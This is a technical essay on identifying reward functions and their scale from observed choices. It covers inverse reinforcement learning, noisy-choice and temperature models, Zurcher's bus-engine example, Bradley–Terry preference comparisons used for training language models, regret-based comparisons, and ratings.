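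Economists have long disagreed about whether there is any utility to find beyond the one that gambles measure. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty, the kind of number that the 0.3 is meant to be, "a meaningless concept". Leonard Savage thought the idea almost obsolete and warned against confusing it with utility measured from gambles. If they are right, 0.55 is the only utility to find, but two people who would describe their liking for B in the same terms can then receive different numbers because one is more nervous about gambling. Peter Wakker called the use of gamble-based utilities in welfare theory "disputable", and adding up several people's rewards is one such use.

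Inverse reinforcement learning has one advantage here, since it assumes that rewards add up over time. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U does not affect the optimal policies when there is no randomness, because an increasing function keeps the highest return highest. An observer can therefore learn about the reward from choices without risk. If A is worth 0 and later rewards count in full, someone who would rather have C once and A once than B twice must value B at less than half of C. If the same person also prefers B to an even chance of A or C, that preference must be due to U. This argument depends on the assumption that rewards add up, and two identical holidays in a row may not be worth twice as much as one.

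Lazzati and Metelli tested the usual assumption that people maximise expected return. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with rewards in money, depending on how much they had already collected. Earlier winnings should not matter to someone who maximises expected return, because they add the same amount to every option, but they affected the answers of 10 of the 15. For example, someone who already has €1,000 might naturally gamble on €150 instead of taking a safe €50, but choose the €50 if they had nothing. A sample of 15 colleagues can't show how common this is in general. The other five were not necessarily risk-neutral, because a person with an exponential U can dislike risk and still ignore past winnings.

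A concave U can't explain all caution either. If it were the reason someone refused an even chance of losing €100 or gaining €110 at any level of wealth, U would have to flatten so quickly that the same person would also refuse an even chance of losing €1,000 or gaining any sum, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Many people seem to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, and an observer who fits either a reward or a U to their choices will mistake some of this aversion to losses for a preference about outcomes.

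Even when the reward is known, U is hard to learn from behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli show that two candidates for U can both fit a person's behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy in another. More environments help, as they do with Amin and Singh's rewards. Someone who knew the person's optimal policies for every possible environment and reward could determine U completely, but only because Lazzati and Metelli fix its values at the lowest and highest possible returns in advance, "to settle the scale".

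They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and U together. That problem has two free multipliers instead of one. Multiplying U by any positive number changes no choice, and neither does multiplying every reward by ten and replacing U(G) with U(G/10).

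## Noisy choice and the temperature

People don't always pick the best option. A commuter who prefers the quick road sometimes takes the scenic one, and does so more often if the two are almost equally good. An observer can therefore learn how much worse an option is from how often someone takes it, without arranging any gambles. This doesn't reveal the reward scale, though, because someone who rarely makes mistakes may have a lot at stake or may just be careful, and their choices look the same either way.

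### Two models of a noisy chooser

A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s, a)), where Q⋆ is the optimal action value, as before, and β is the *inverse temperature*. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes more likely. The *temperature* is λ = 1/β, so choices are noisier at higher temperatures. The names come from physics, where the molecules of a hot gas spread over more energy levels than those of a cold one. Usage varies, and Skalse and Abate (2025) call β itself the temperature in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

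With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their values. Taking natural logarithms gives

log-odds = β × gap.

An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the gap from the choice frequencies. Suppose the agent with three states from earlier is noisy, with β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.8. If its rewards for A, B and C are (0, 0.1, 1), it goes to C 95.6% of the time and to B 2.6% of the time. If they are (0, 0.9, 1), it goes to C 59.2% of the time and to B 39.7% of the time.

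The same is true of Zurcher's garage. Replacing a good engine loses him 5 and keeping a worn one loses him 1. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he makes the first mistake 0.7% of the time and the second 27% of the time. The log-odds of choosing correctly are 5 and 1, so the observer learns that the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. Learning this ratio takes a lot of data when mistakes are rare. In a hundred decisions about good engines, Zurcher would probably make no mistakes, and the observer would learn only that replacing a good engine is much worse than keeping it.

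The other standard model is the *maximum-causal-entropy* policy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. It belongs to someone who gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is 0 for someone who always does the same thing and 0.69 for someone who tosses a coin between two actions. Including the bonus, choosing with probabilities π(a | s) is worth

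Σ π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s)].

At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires the expression in square brackets to be the same for every action, and the whole sum then equals that common number, which is the value of the state, V(s). Solving for the probability gives

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Since the probabilities add up to 1,

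V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where E is the average over next states. This is the *soft Bellman equation*. It replaces the largest action value in Bellman's equation with a smooth approximation, and it also has only one solution.

The two models differ in how the person treats their own later choices. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if they would make no mistakes afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy chooser takes the randomness of later choices into account and counts it as a benefit. Here is how often each makes the right decision in Zurcher's garage.

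| Right decision | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | Maximum causal entropy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a good engine | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Replace a worn engine | 73.1% | 67.8% |

Keeping and replacing a worn engine are close in value, so the second chooser sometimes does one and sometimes the other, and gets a large bonus for varying its choice. The bonus makes having a worn engine less bad, so the chooser has less reason to replace it.

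The differences are small here, and Skalse and colleagues prove that both policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward. For a given β, either policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that preserve the average reward of each action. Because β is given, the policy also determines the reward's scale, which choices between gambles leave undetermined.

Both models also assume a particular relationship between the size of a mistake and its frequency. If someone presses the wrong button 12% of the time regardless of the stakes, the frequency of those mistakes is not evidence about value.

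### The rewards that fit a noisy policy

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a given maximum-causal-entropy policy. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the policy gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). Since Q(s, a) is also R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], any reward that fits must have the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with its own value function as v.

The converse also holds: any function v of states gives a reward that fits. To check this, define R by the formula and try v as the value function. The action values are then λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and putting these into the soft Bellman equation gives

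λ log Σ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation, and since there is only one solution, v is the value function of this reward and π is its policy. The last two terms of the formula are, on average, potential-based shaping with −v as the potential.

Counting dimensions gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The garage has four rewards, two independent probabilities and two free values. The following rewards all produce the maximum-causal-entropy policy above, with λ = 1.

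| v(good), v(worn) | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.65, −14.33 | −1 | −7 | −4 | −7 |
| 0, 0 | −0.01 | −5.07 | −1.13 | −0.39 |
| 25.35, 20.67 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first row contains Zurcher's actual costs. The second is the logarithm of his policy, and describes someone who gains nothing by looking ahead, because every state is worth the same. Cao and colleagues point out that many learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. The third row is the first with 7 added to every entry.

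The observer's choice of row doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. With Zurcher's actual costs, a manager who starts with a worn engine has an expected return of −15 from always replacing worn engines and keeping good ones, and −20 from never replacing any. With the rewards in the second row, the returns are −0.67 and −5.67, so the difference is still 5.

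It does matter when the environment changes. Suppose engines start wearing out half the time instead of a quarter. With his actual costs, Zurcher replaces a worn engine 51% of the time, down from 68%, because a new one won't last as long. Someone with the rewards in the second row still replaces 68% of worn engines, since all states are still worth the same. An observer who sees the garage before and after the change can tell the two apart.

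Cao and colleagues prove this in general. Two observed policies give two formulas for the same reward, one with the values v from the first environment and one with the values ṽ from the second. Equating them for every state and action gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward except for a constant added to every step. Observing policies for the same reward under two discount factors can also be enough. In the garage, either a new discount factor or a new rate of wear would be enough. The reward must depend only on the state and the action. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

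This result is stronger than Amin and Singh's for optimal choosers, which leaves the scale undetermined. Cao and colleagues call that natural, because Amin and Singh's setting has no entropy bonus. Noisy choices seem to reveal the scale here, but Cao and colleagues assume throughout that the observer knows λ, which appears in all their equations, and that λ is the same in both environments.

### Reward and temperature change together

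Without that assumption the scale is free again. Written out in full, the soft Bellman equation for the reward R and the temperature λ is

V(s) = λ log Σ exp((R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/λ).

Multiply both sides by a positive number c, and also multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by c:

cV(s) = cλ log Σ exp((cR(s, a) + γE[cV(s′)])/(cλ)).

This is the soft Bellman equation for the reward cR and the temperature cλ, and cV solves it. There is no other solution, so cV is the new value function and the new action values are cQ. The new policy is

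exp((cQ(s, a) − cV(s))/(cλ)) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

which is the old one. So (cR, cλ) and (R, λ) lead to the same policy for every positive c. For a Boltzmann-rational person the argument takes one line: multiplying R by c multiplies Q⋆ by c, and dividing β by c cancels this out.

Setting c = 1/λ shows that every noisy chooser behaves exactly like someone with a temperature of 1 and the reward R/λ. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the policy determines R/λ up to shaping, but every positive λ fits equally well. Observing more environments doesn't help identify λ, because the proof works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. For example, an agent with rewards (0, 90, 100) and β = 0.05 goes to C 59.2% of the time and to B 39.7%, just like an agent with rewards (0, 0.9, 1) and β = 5.

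Suppose someone chooses one of two options 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and the log-odds are about 2. The gap in value is therefore about 2 if β = 1 and about 0.5 if β = 4. Repeating the choice ten thousand times would make the estimate of 88% more precise, but it would not show which gap is correct.

A program that learns rewards needs a value for λ, and the usual choice is 1. This sets the unit of reward as the gap at which the person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. If the person's λ is really 10, the program infers rewards a tenth of their true size but predicts the person's choices just as well. A perfect fit with λ = 1 is therefore no evidence that λ is 1, though a wrong λ doesn't harm planning for one person.

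Some researchers fix the size of the reward instead and let the temperature vary. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) did this in *TRAIL-IRL* to group the tracks of migrating animals by what the animals want and how consistently they pursue it. They fitted their model to 140 autumn tracks from 79 white storks, and the best version had four rewards and three temperatures. Among storks with the same reward, those with higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be farther ahead on the route. Zhu, Fang and Zheng suggest that the birds in front may be searching for rising air, which the others then find by following them.

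But doubling a stork's temperature has exactly the same effect on its behaviour as halving its reward. The same track can therefore be described as the stork flying less consistently or caring less about where it goes. Zhu, Fang and Zheng prove that, under certain conditions, a model with a single temperature cannot reproduce their mixture of temperatures with the same number of groups. This result depends on their rule that all rewards be normalised, because a single temperature would be enough if the rewards could differ in size.

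### The economists' error term

Economists derive the same choice probabilities without assuming that anyone makes mistakes or enjoys being unpredictable. In Rust's model, each action has an extra payoff every month that Zurcher sees and the analyst doesn't. For example, a mechanic might be free, or the garage might be short of buses. Zurcher always picks the action with the highest total. If the extra payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), his choice probabilities are those of the maximum-causal-entropy policy with λ = τ.

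In this model, a high temperature means that circumstances the analyst can't see matter a lot to Zurcher, not that he is careless. Kang notes that no data on states and actions can distinguish these two explanations. The scale of the payoffs is still arbitrary, as it is with an optimal chooser, because multiplying every payoff by ten, seen and unseen, doesn't change which option has the highest total. Economists therefore fix the scale parameter of the unseen part, usually at 1, which gives it a standard deviation of about 1.28.

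The same convention is standard in transport research, where analysts estimate how travellers weigh time against money. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, gives each feature a coefficient and multiplies all the coefficients by a scale parameter μ, which corresponds to β. The data determine only the products of μ and the coefficients, so analysts set μ to 1. Suppose the estimates for one city are −0.1 for each minute and −0.5 for each euro, and for another city −0.05 and −0.25. An hour is worth €12 in both cities, because the ratio of the coefficients doesn't depend on μ. Offered a route that saves ten minutes for an extra €1, 62% of travellers in the first city take it, but only 56% in the second. Travellers in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or may respond twice as much to things that aren't in the data. Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even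 though the data can't identify it, and that analysts should remember this when they apply the model in a particular setting.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out that an economist using a model like Rust's has to assume three things: the distribution of the unseen payoffs, the discount factor, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Once the economist has fixed all three, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. Different assumptions lead to a different set that fits the choices just as well.

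The shape of the noise distribution matters as well as its scale. If one option is chosen over an alternative 88% of the time and another is chosen over the same alternative 98% of the time, the second option's gap over the alternative is about twice the first's with Gumbel payoffs, but about 1.8 times with normal (bell-shaped) payoffs. So even the ratio between two of a person's gaps depends partly on an assumption about noise, though much less than the scale does.

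The discount factor is a separate problem. Abbring and Daljord (2018) say it is well known that choices don't identify it without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar recall Charles Manski's observation that for any model of a forward-looking person, some model of a person who ignores the future fits the data at least as well. People also may not discount by a constant factor γ.

Skalse and Abate consider people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. In advance, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in such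 ways generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to find the policy that is best for them. This is a worse problem than not knowing the reward's scale, because changing the scale doesn't change which policy is best.

Fixing the rewards for a reference action can't determine the scale. The usual choice is to give one action a reward of zero in every state. The third row in the table of rewards that fit Zurcher's policy does this for replacement, and keeping an engine is then worth 6 if it is good and 3 if it is worn. With λ = 10 instead of 1, these become 60 and 30, and replacement is still worth zero. Kang describes this convention as fixing the "location" of the reward, like choosing where zero goes on a thermometer.

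Knowing the true cost of a replacement wouldn't be enough either. If that cost is 7, keeping a good engine is worth −7 + 6λ and keeping a worn one is worth −7 + 3λ, and Zurcher's choices fit any positive λ. A reward scale, like a thermometer's, needs two fixed points, and the second would have to come from something other than these choices.

### Recent work

The identification results of 2025 and 2026 are more general than the earlier ones, but they also take the temperature as given. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the temperature λ as known, along with the states, the actions and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the temperature β and fixes it in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets the scale of the unseen payoffs to 1, so the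 reward is measured in units of that scale.

Van der Laan and colleagues write that the scale of the reward and the temperature "are not separately identified". They therefore set the temperature to 1 and interpret all rewards and policy values "in these normalized units". This wording is better than calling λ known, which would suggest that someone had measured it. Measuring it would take evidence from outside the model, such as signs of how carefully a person was choosing.

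The normalised units also differ between people. Suppose one commuter takes the quicker of two roads 88% of the time and another takes it 98% of the time. If the temperature is set to 1 for both, the reward for the quicker road is higher by about 2 for the first commuter and about 4 for the second. The second commuter may care twice as much about getting home early, or may care just as much as the first and choose with half the noise.

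## What comparisons between outcomes reveal

An observer who watches someone act learns only about the situations that happen to arise. It is often easier to describe two courses of events and ask the person which is better. Companies that train language models collect many such answers by showing people two replies to the same request. They pool the answers of many people, but suppose for now that one person answers every question many times.

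### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)])),

where u is the value of an outcome to that person and β is the inverse temperature. This is Boltzmann-rational choice with two options, so the log-odds of preferring x are β times the gap in value. The model takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, although Ernst Zermelo had worked with it earlier, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

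Suppose someone prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 88.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 2, so the reward gaps are 1/β and 2/β, and B is twice as far above C as A is above B. The gap between A and C must then be 3/β, so the model predicts that the person will prefer A to C 95.3% of the time.

The observer can identify the values without asking about every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits a 1957 paper by Ford with showing when this is possible, and *ResponseRank* (2025) states the condition that the comparisons must form a "strongly connected" network. However we divide the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group must sometimes win against one in the other. If one outcome won every comparison, raising its value would always improve the fit, so its estimate would grow without limit. When the condition holds,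 the data determine all the values except for a constant added to each of them. According to work reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, then finds the true values if the person follows the model.

These results set β to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that lead to the Bradley–Terry model, as a requirement that the logistic noise have a scale of 1. Someone with values twice as large and half the β would give the same answers.

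### Noisy and perfect comparisons

When the outcomes are courses of events, or trajectories, the value of each is its return, and the observer tries to infer the reward function that produces these returns. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined about the reward function in four cases, even with unlimited comparisons. A *fragment* is a finite stretch of a trajectory, and in a perfect comparison the person always prefers the higher return.

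| Evidence | What it leaves free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Scale, unless the observer knows β |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping, and scale unless the observer knows β |
| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Scale, and in some environments much more |
| Perfect comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping and scale at least |

As with gambles, the rewards of impossible steps can also take any value, and for full trajectories the shaping potential must be the same in all starting states.

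The first case leaves so little free because one of the fragments may have no steps at all, and therefore a return of 0. If the person prefers a single step to no step with frequency p, the reward of that step is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p)).

With β = 1, Zurcher would prefer a month of keeping a good engine to no month at all 26.9% of the time. The log-odds are −1, so the month's reward is −1. He would prefer a month of keeping a worn engine to no month 1.8% of the time, so that month's reward is −4. Adding a constant or a shaping term to the rewards would change these percentages, so the comparisons determine both.

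Zurcher would probably struggle to answer such a question, though. If he only compares fragments with the same number of steps, his answers again cannot determine the constant, because adding the same number to every step changes both returns equally. The constant can matter a great deal in a task that ends, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A robot that loses 1 with every step until it reaches its goal will hurry there, while one that gains 1 with every step will avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between fragments of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards.

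Noisy comparisons of full trajectories reveal the differences between their returns, but not the returns themselves. When the engine is worn, Zurcher prefers replacing it at once (a return of −11) to replacing it a month later (−12.8) 85.8% of the time. The man with shaped rewards does the same, because his returns, −21 and −22.8, also differ by 1.8.

Perfect comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either play safe, which is worth 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes perfectly will always prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, so an observer can't tell from these preferences whether the risk is worth taking.

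Now suppose the person is noisy, with β = 0.1. They choose safety over losing 73.1% of the time. They choose winning over safety 75.0% of the time if the win is 11, and 71.1% of the time if it is 9. The more consistent preference has the larger gap in reward, so the observer can tell whether to take the risk. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals only which outcome is better, however often the observer asks. With a noisy person, the observer can also infer how much better it is from how often they choose the other outcome.

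As with noisy behaviour, this works only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call relying on noise "an undesirable crutch", because it is supposed to represent human error.

In some environments, perfect comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because the person can compare fragments of different lengths. If one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ, taking the second action once is exactly as good as taking the first action twice. The person's indifference then fixes the ratio between the two rewards, leaving only their scale unknown. In environments at the other extreme, the comparisons fix only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero, as in the example with the risky action. Skalse and colleagues prove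 that every environment lies at or between these extremes. They leave open exactly what perfect comparisons of full trajectories reveal.

### How much depends on the assumed noise

Bradley–Terry is one of a family of models. Halpern and colleagues write the general form as

P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). The logistic function gives Bradley–Terry. The main alternative, the probit model, takes F from the normal distribution.

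The ratio between two gaps depends on the assumed noise, as it does for the economists' unseen payoffs. If the person prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 88.1% of the time, the gaps under the probit model are 0.62 and 1.18 standard deviations of the noise. The second gap is therefore about 1.9 times the first, whereas under the logistic model it is twice the first. The probability that the person will prefer A to C is 96.4% under the probit model and 95.3% under the logistic model. Telling these predictions apart would take about 1,500 answers to that one question, more than most people would be willing to give. The unit is arbitrary in both models, because gaps are multiples of 1/β in the logistic model and of the noise's standard deviation in the probit model.

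For any F, a higher frequency means a larger gap, which was enough to decide about the risky action, and equal frequencies mean equal gaps. Suppose an outcome M lies between B and C, and the person prefers B to M 73.1% of the time. Under the logistic model, they will also prefer M to C 73.1% of the time, whereas under the probit model the frequency will be 71.3%. If the observed frequency is 73.1%, the gap between B and C is exactly twice the gap between A and B, whatever the shape of F. With a fine enough range of outcomes, an observer could mark out many equal steps in this way and measure every gap in steps, but the size of a step would still be unknown.

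Even this assumes that the same F applies to every pair. A commuter may find it easy to compare two similar roads and hard to compare a shorter drive with a prettier one, and the gap in reward will look smaller in the harder comparison.

Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming the wrong F can bias the inferred rewards and lead to worse policies. His methods put no restriction on F and learn a policy from the comparisons without first estimating a reward.

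### Sums of rewards or regret

We also don't know what people compare when they choose between fragments. Suppose Zurcher sees two one-month fragments that both start with a worn engine. In one he keeps the engine, at a cost of 4, and in the other he replaces it, at a cost of 7. If he compares the sums of rewards within the fragments and β is 1, he prefers keeping the engine 95.3% of the time. But replacing it is the right decision, because the benefits come after the month ends, so he may well prefer that fragment.

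Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*. The regret of a step is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), which is how much worse the action is than the best one, and the regret of a fragment is the sum over its steps. Keeping a worn engine has a regret of 1 and replacing it has a regret of 0, so someone who compares regret prefers the replacement 73.1% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes that this person compares sums of rewards will conclude that replacing an engine costs 1 less than keeping a worn one.

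Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always lead to a reward with the right optimal policies, whether or not the answers are noisy. The reason is simple. Fragments that contain only optimal actions have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the optimal fragments come out on top. Together they show every optimal action. Comparisons of sums have no such guarantee in three situations:

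- The answers are perfect, as in the example with the risky action.
- The fragments all have the same length and the task can end at different times.
- The fragments have only one step and the observer doesn't know the discount factor, which has no effect on the sum of a single reward.

The third situation is the usual one for language models, where people compare single replies. All of this is consistent with the results for noisy fragments, because Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given and let the person compare fragments of different lengths.

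Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if it leads to the right optimal policies, which is a weaker requirement than finding the reward itself. If regret comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry noise model and the observer knows β, the observer can recover the size of every regret. This leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as observing a noisy policy does. Comparisons of summed rewards can therefore reveal more about the reward, but comparisons of regret are safer for planning.

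To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, with small gains for coins and losses for roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move fragments of the game. Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

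Each model's score is its average log loss on answers not used for fitting, where lower is better. Giving each answer a 50% probability would score 0.69. The model based on sums of rewards scored 0.62 and the one based on regret scored 0.57, so they typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 56%, respectively. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual answers well.

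A more flexible model shows where both regret and comparing sums go wrong. It gives separate weights to the value of a fragment's first state, the sum of its rewards and the value of its last state. In a game without chance, regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and comparing sums corresponds to 0, 1 and 0. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. People gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half weight to where it started.

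The constant also caused trouble in practice. When Knox and colleagues used only their first batch of answers and assumed that people compare sums, they learned rewards whose policies did worse than moving at random. They then collected more answers, including some about pairs in which one fragment ended sooner than the other. Answers about these pairs show whether an extra move is good or bad. With all the data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model more often did so with less data.

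People's answers also depend on how the question is presented. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same kind of game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In groups of nine, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred moved answers slightly towards sums. Asking about "better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because people lean towards regret anyway. Showing groups of about 40 people each fragment's sum or regret moved their answers towards the number they saw.

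Another weakness of regret is that it requires the person to know the best action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, but wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right. They will approve when it goes left. An observer who uses regret to interpret this approval, and assumes that the person understands the grid, will infer a large reward on the left.

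Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people instead compare the rewards so far plus their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. The observer fits the reward and the estimate separately. In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, this recovered the same reward from two people with different beliefs, though recovering it fairly accurately took roughly 15,000 comparisons. The method also works for someone who compares only sums, because their estimate of what follows is zero. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model, between sums and regret.

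Comparisons can't reveal the reward scale, whether people judge by sums, regrets or estimates of what will follow, because all three grow in proportion to the rewards and a smaller β cancels this out. Marklund and Van Roy rescale the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring their error. Knox and colleagues fit a scaling factor for each model before comparing its predictions. They could interpret this factor because they had taught people the rewards in dollars. In the flexible model, one extra dollar within a fragment raised the log-odds of preferring that fragment by 0.34, which turns an even choice into a 58% preference. Outside such a game, the observer doesn't know a person's rewards in advance.

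### Ratings

A numerical rating seems to provide the scale that comparisons lack. An observer who knew the exact return of every full trajectory would know the reward's scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only remaining ambiguity would be potential shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states. The exact returns of all trajectory fragments would determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale.

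But someone who rates outcomes from 1 to 10 has to decide what 1 and 10 mean. Suppose Zurcher gives 1 to the worst outcome he has in mind and 10 to the best, and spaces the others evenly by return:

rating = 1 + 9 × (G − G_worst)/(G_best − G_worst).

He starts with a worn engine and considers replacing it at once (−11), replacing it after a month (−12.8) and keeping it forever (−20). He rates these options 10, 8.2 and 1. If his costs were ten times higher, every difference in the formula would be ten times larger, but the ratings would stay the same.

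If he also considers replacing the engine every month, which has a return of −35, that outcome is now rated 1. The other three ratings become 10, 9.3 and 6.6, although his rewards have not changed. On both scales, the gap between the second and third outcomes is four times the gap between the first and second. Such ratings therefore determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, just as choices between gambles do.

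Ratings provide this information with fewer questions and without any assumption about mistakes, because a single rating shows roughly how far an outcome lies between the endpoints. But the observer has to assume that the person spaces the numbers evenly. If someone avoids 1 and 10, or treats the step from 9 to 10 as larger than the step from 5 to 6, their ratings are reliable only about the order of the outcomes. Rounding to whole numbers loses further information.

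## Evidence that could separate reward scale from temperature

Noisy choices and comparisons determine a person's reward divided by their temperature, R/λ, but not R or λ separately. One more fact about either would be enough to separate them. Researchers have looked for such a fact in people who share a goal, in rules about how large a reward may be, in tasks with a known reward, and in how long people take to decide.

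### People who want the same thing

The two commuters from the earlier example choose the quicker of two roads 88% and 98% of the time, so their log-odds are about 2 and 4. If both gain equally from the quicker road, the second has half the temperature, and if both have the same temperature, the second gains twice as much. Without either assumption, the second might gain ten times as much and have five times the temperature, or gain half as much and have a quarter of the temperature.

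Observing more choices can refute the assumption that two people share a reward function, but it can never confirm that their rewards are the same size. If the second commuter's log-odds are 2 times the first's for one pair of roads and 3 times for another, no common reward can explain both commuters. If the ratio is 2 for every pair, one reward function can explain both, but the reward may still be larger for one commuter than for the other.

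Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, build a method called IRLEED on this assumption. Their demonstrators all attempt the same task, some more skilfully than others. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. Demonstrator i pursues θ + ε_i instead, where ε_i is a personal bias, and chooses with inverse temperature β_i. Behaviour depends only on the product

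β_i(θ + ε_i).

If nobody is biased, the products are β₁θ, β₂θ and so on, and their relative sizes give the ratios of the temperatures. The overall scale still can't be identified, just as it can't for one person.

Once people can be biased, even the ratios are uncertain. The program could set θ to zero and explain each person's behavior entirely by their own ε_i. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is one of the best-fitting answers but not the only one, so they can't guarantee that IRLEED finds it. In practice they add a penalty that keeps the biases small. This doesn't determine the scale either, because dividing θ and all the biases by ten and multiplying every β by ten fits the data equally well and reduces the penalty. The fitted scale therefore depends on where the fitting starts and when it stops.

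IRLEED can still be useful for learning a task. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on a grid with five simulated demonstrators at a time, across 121 combinations of noise and bias. On average, its policies did 30.3% better than those of a standard method that treats every demonstrator as the same expert. The score was the true reward the policies collected, so it doesn't show whether IRLEED found the right temperatures.

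When IRLEED estimates the shared reward, it weights each person's data by β_i, so consistent people have more influence. This is sensible for a video game, where erratic play is usually due to a lack of skill. But if the demonstrators want different things, the weighting favours the preferences of whoever chooses more consistently.

### Rewards of a fixed size

An analyst can also remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of the rewards. TRAIL-IRL, Zhu, Fang and Zheng's method for grouping animal tracks, requires the average reward over the actions in each state to be zero (centring) and the root mean square of all the rewards to be 1. Centring prevents the reward from being shaped, and fixing the root mean square prevents it from being rescaled. Any noisy policy then fits exactly one reward and one temperature, unless it chooses uniformly at random in every state.

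The two rules affect Zurcher's costs as follows if he behaves according to the maximum-causal-entropy model with a temperature of 1, and all states and actions count equally.

| | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs | −1 | −7 | −4 | −7 | 1 |
| Centred | 2.79 | −2.79 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 1 |
| Centred and rescaled | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.49 |

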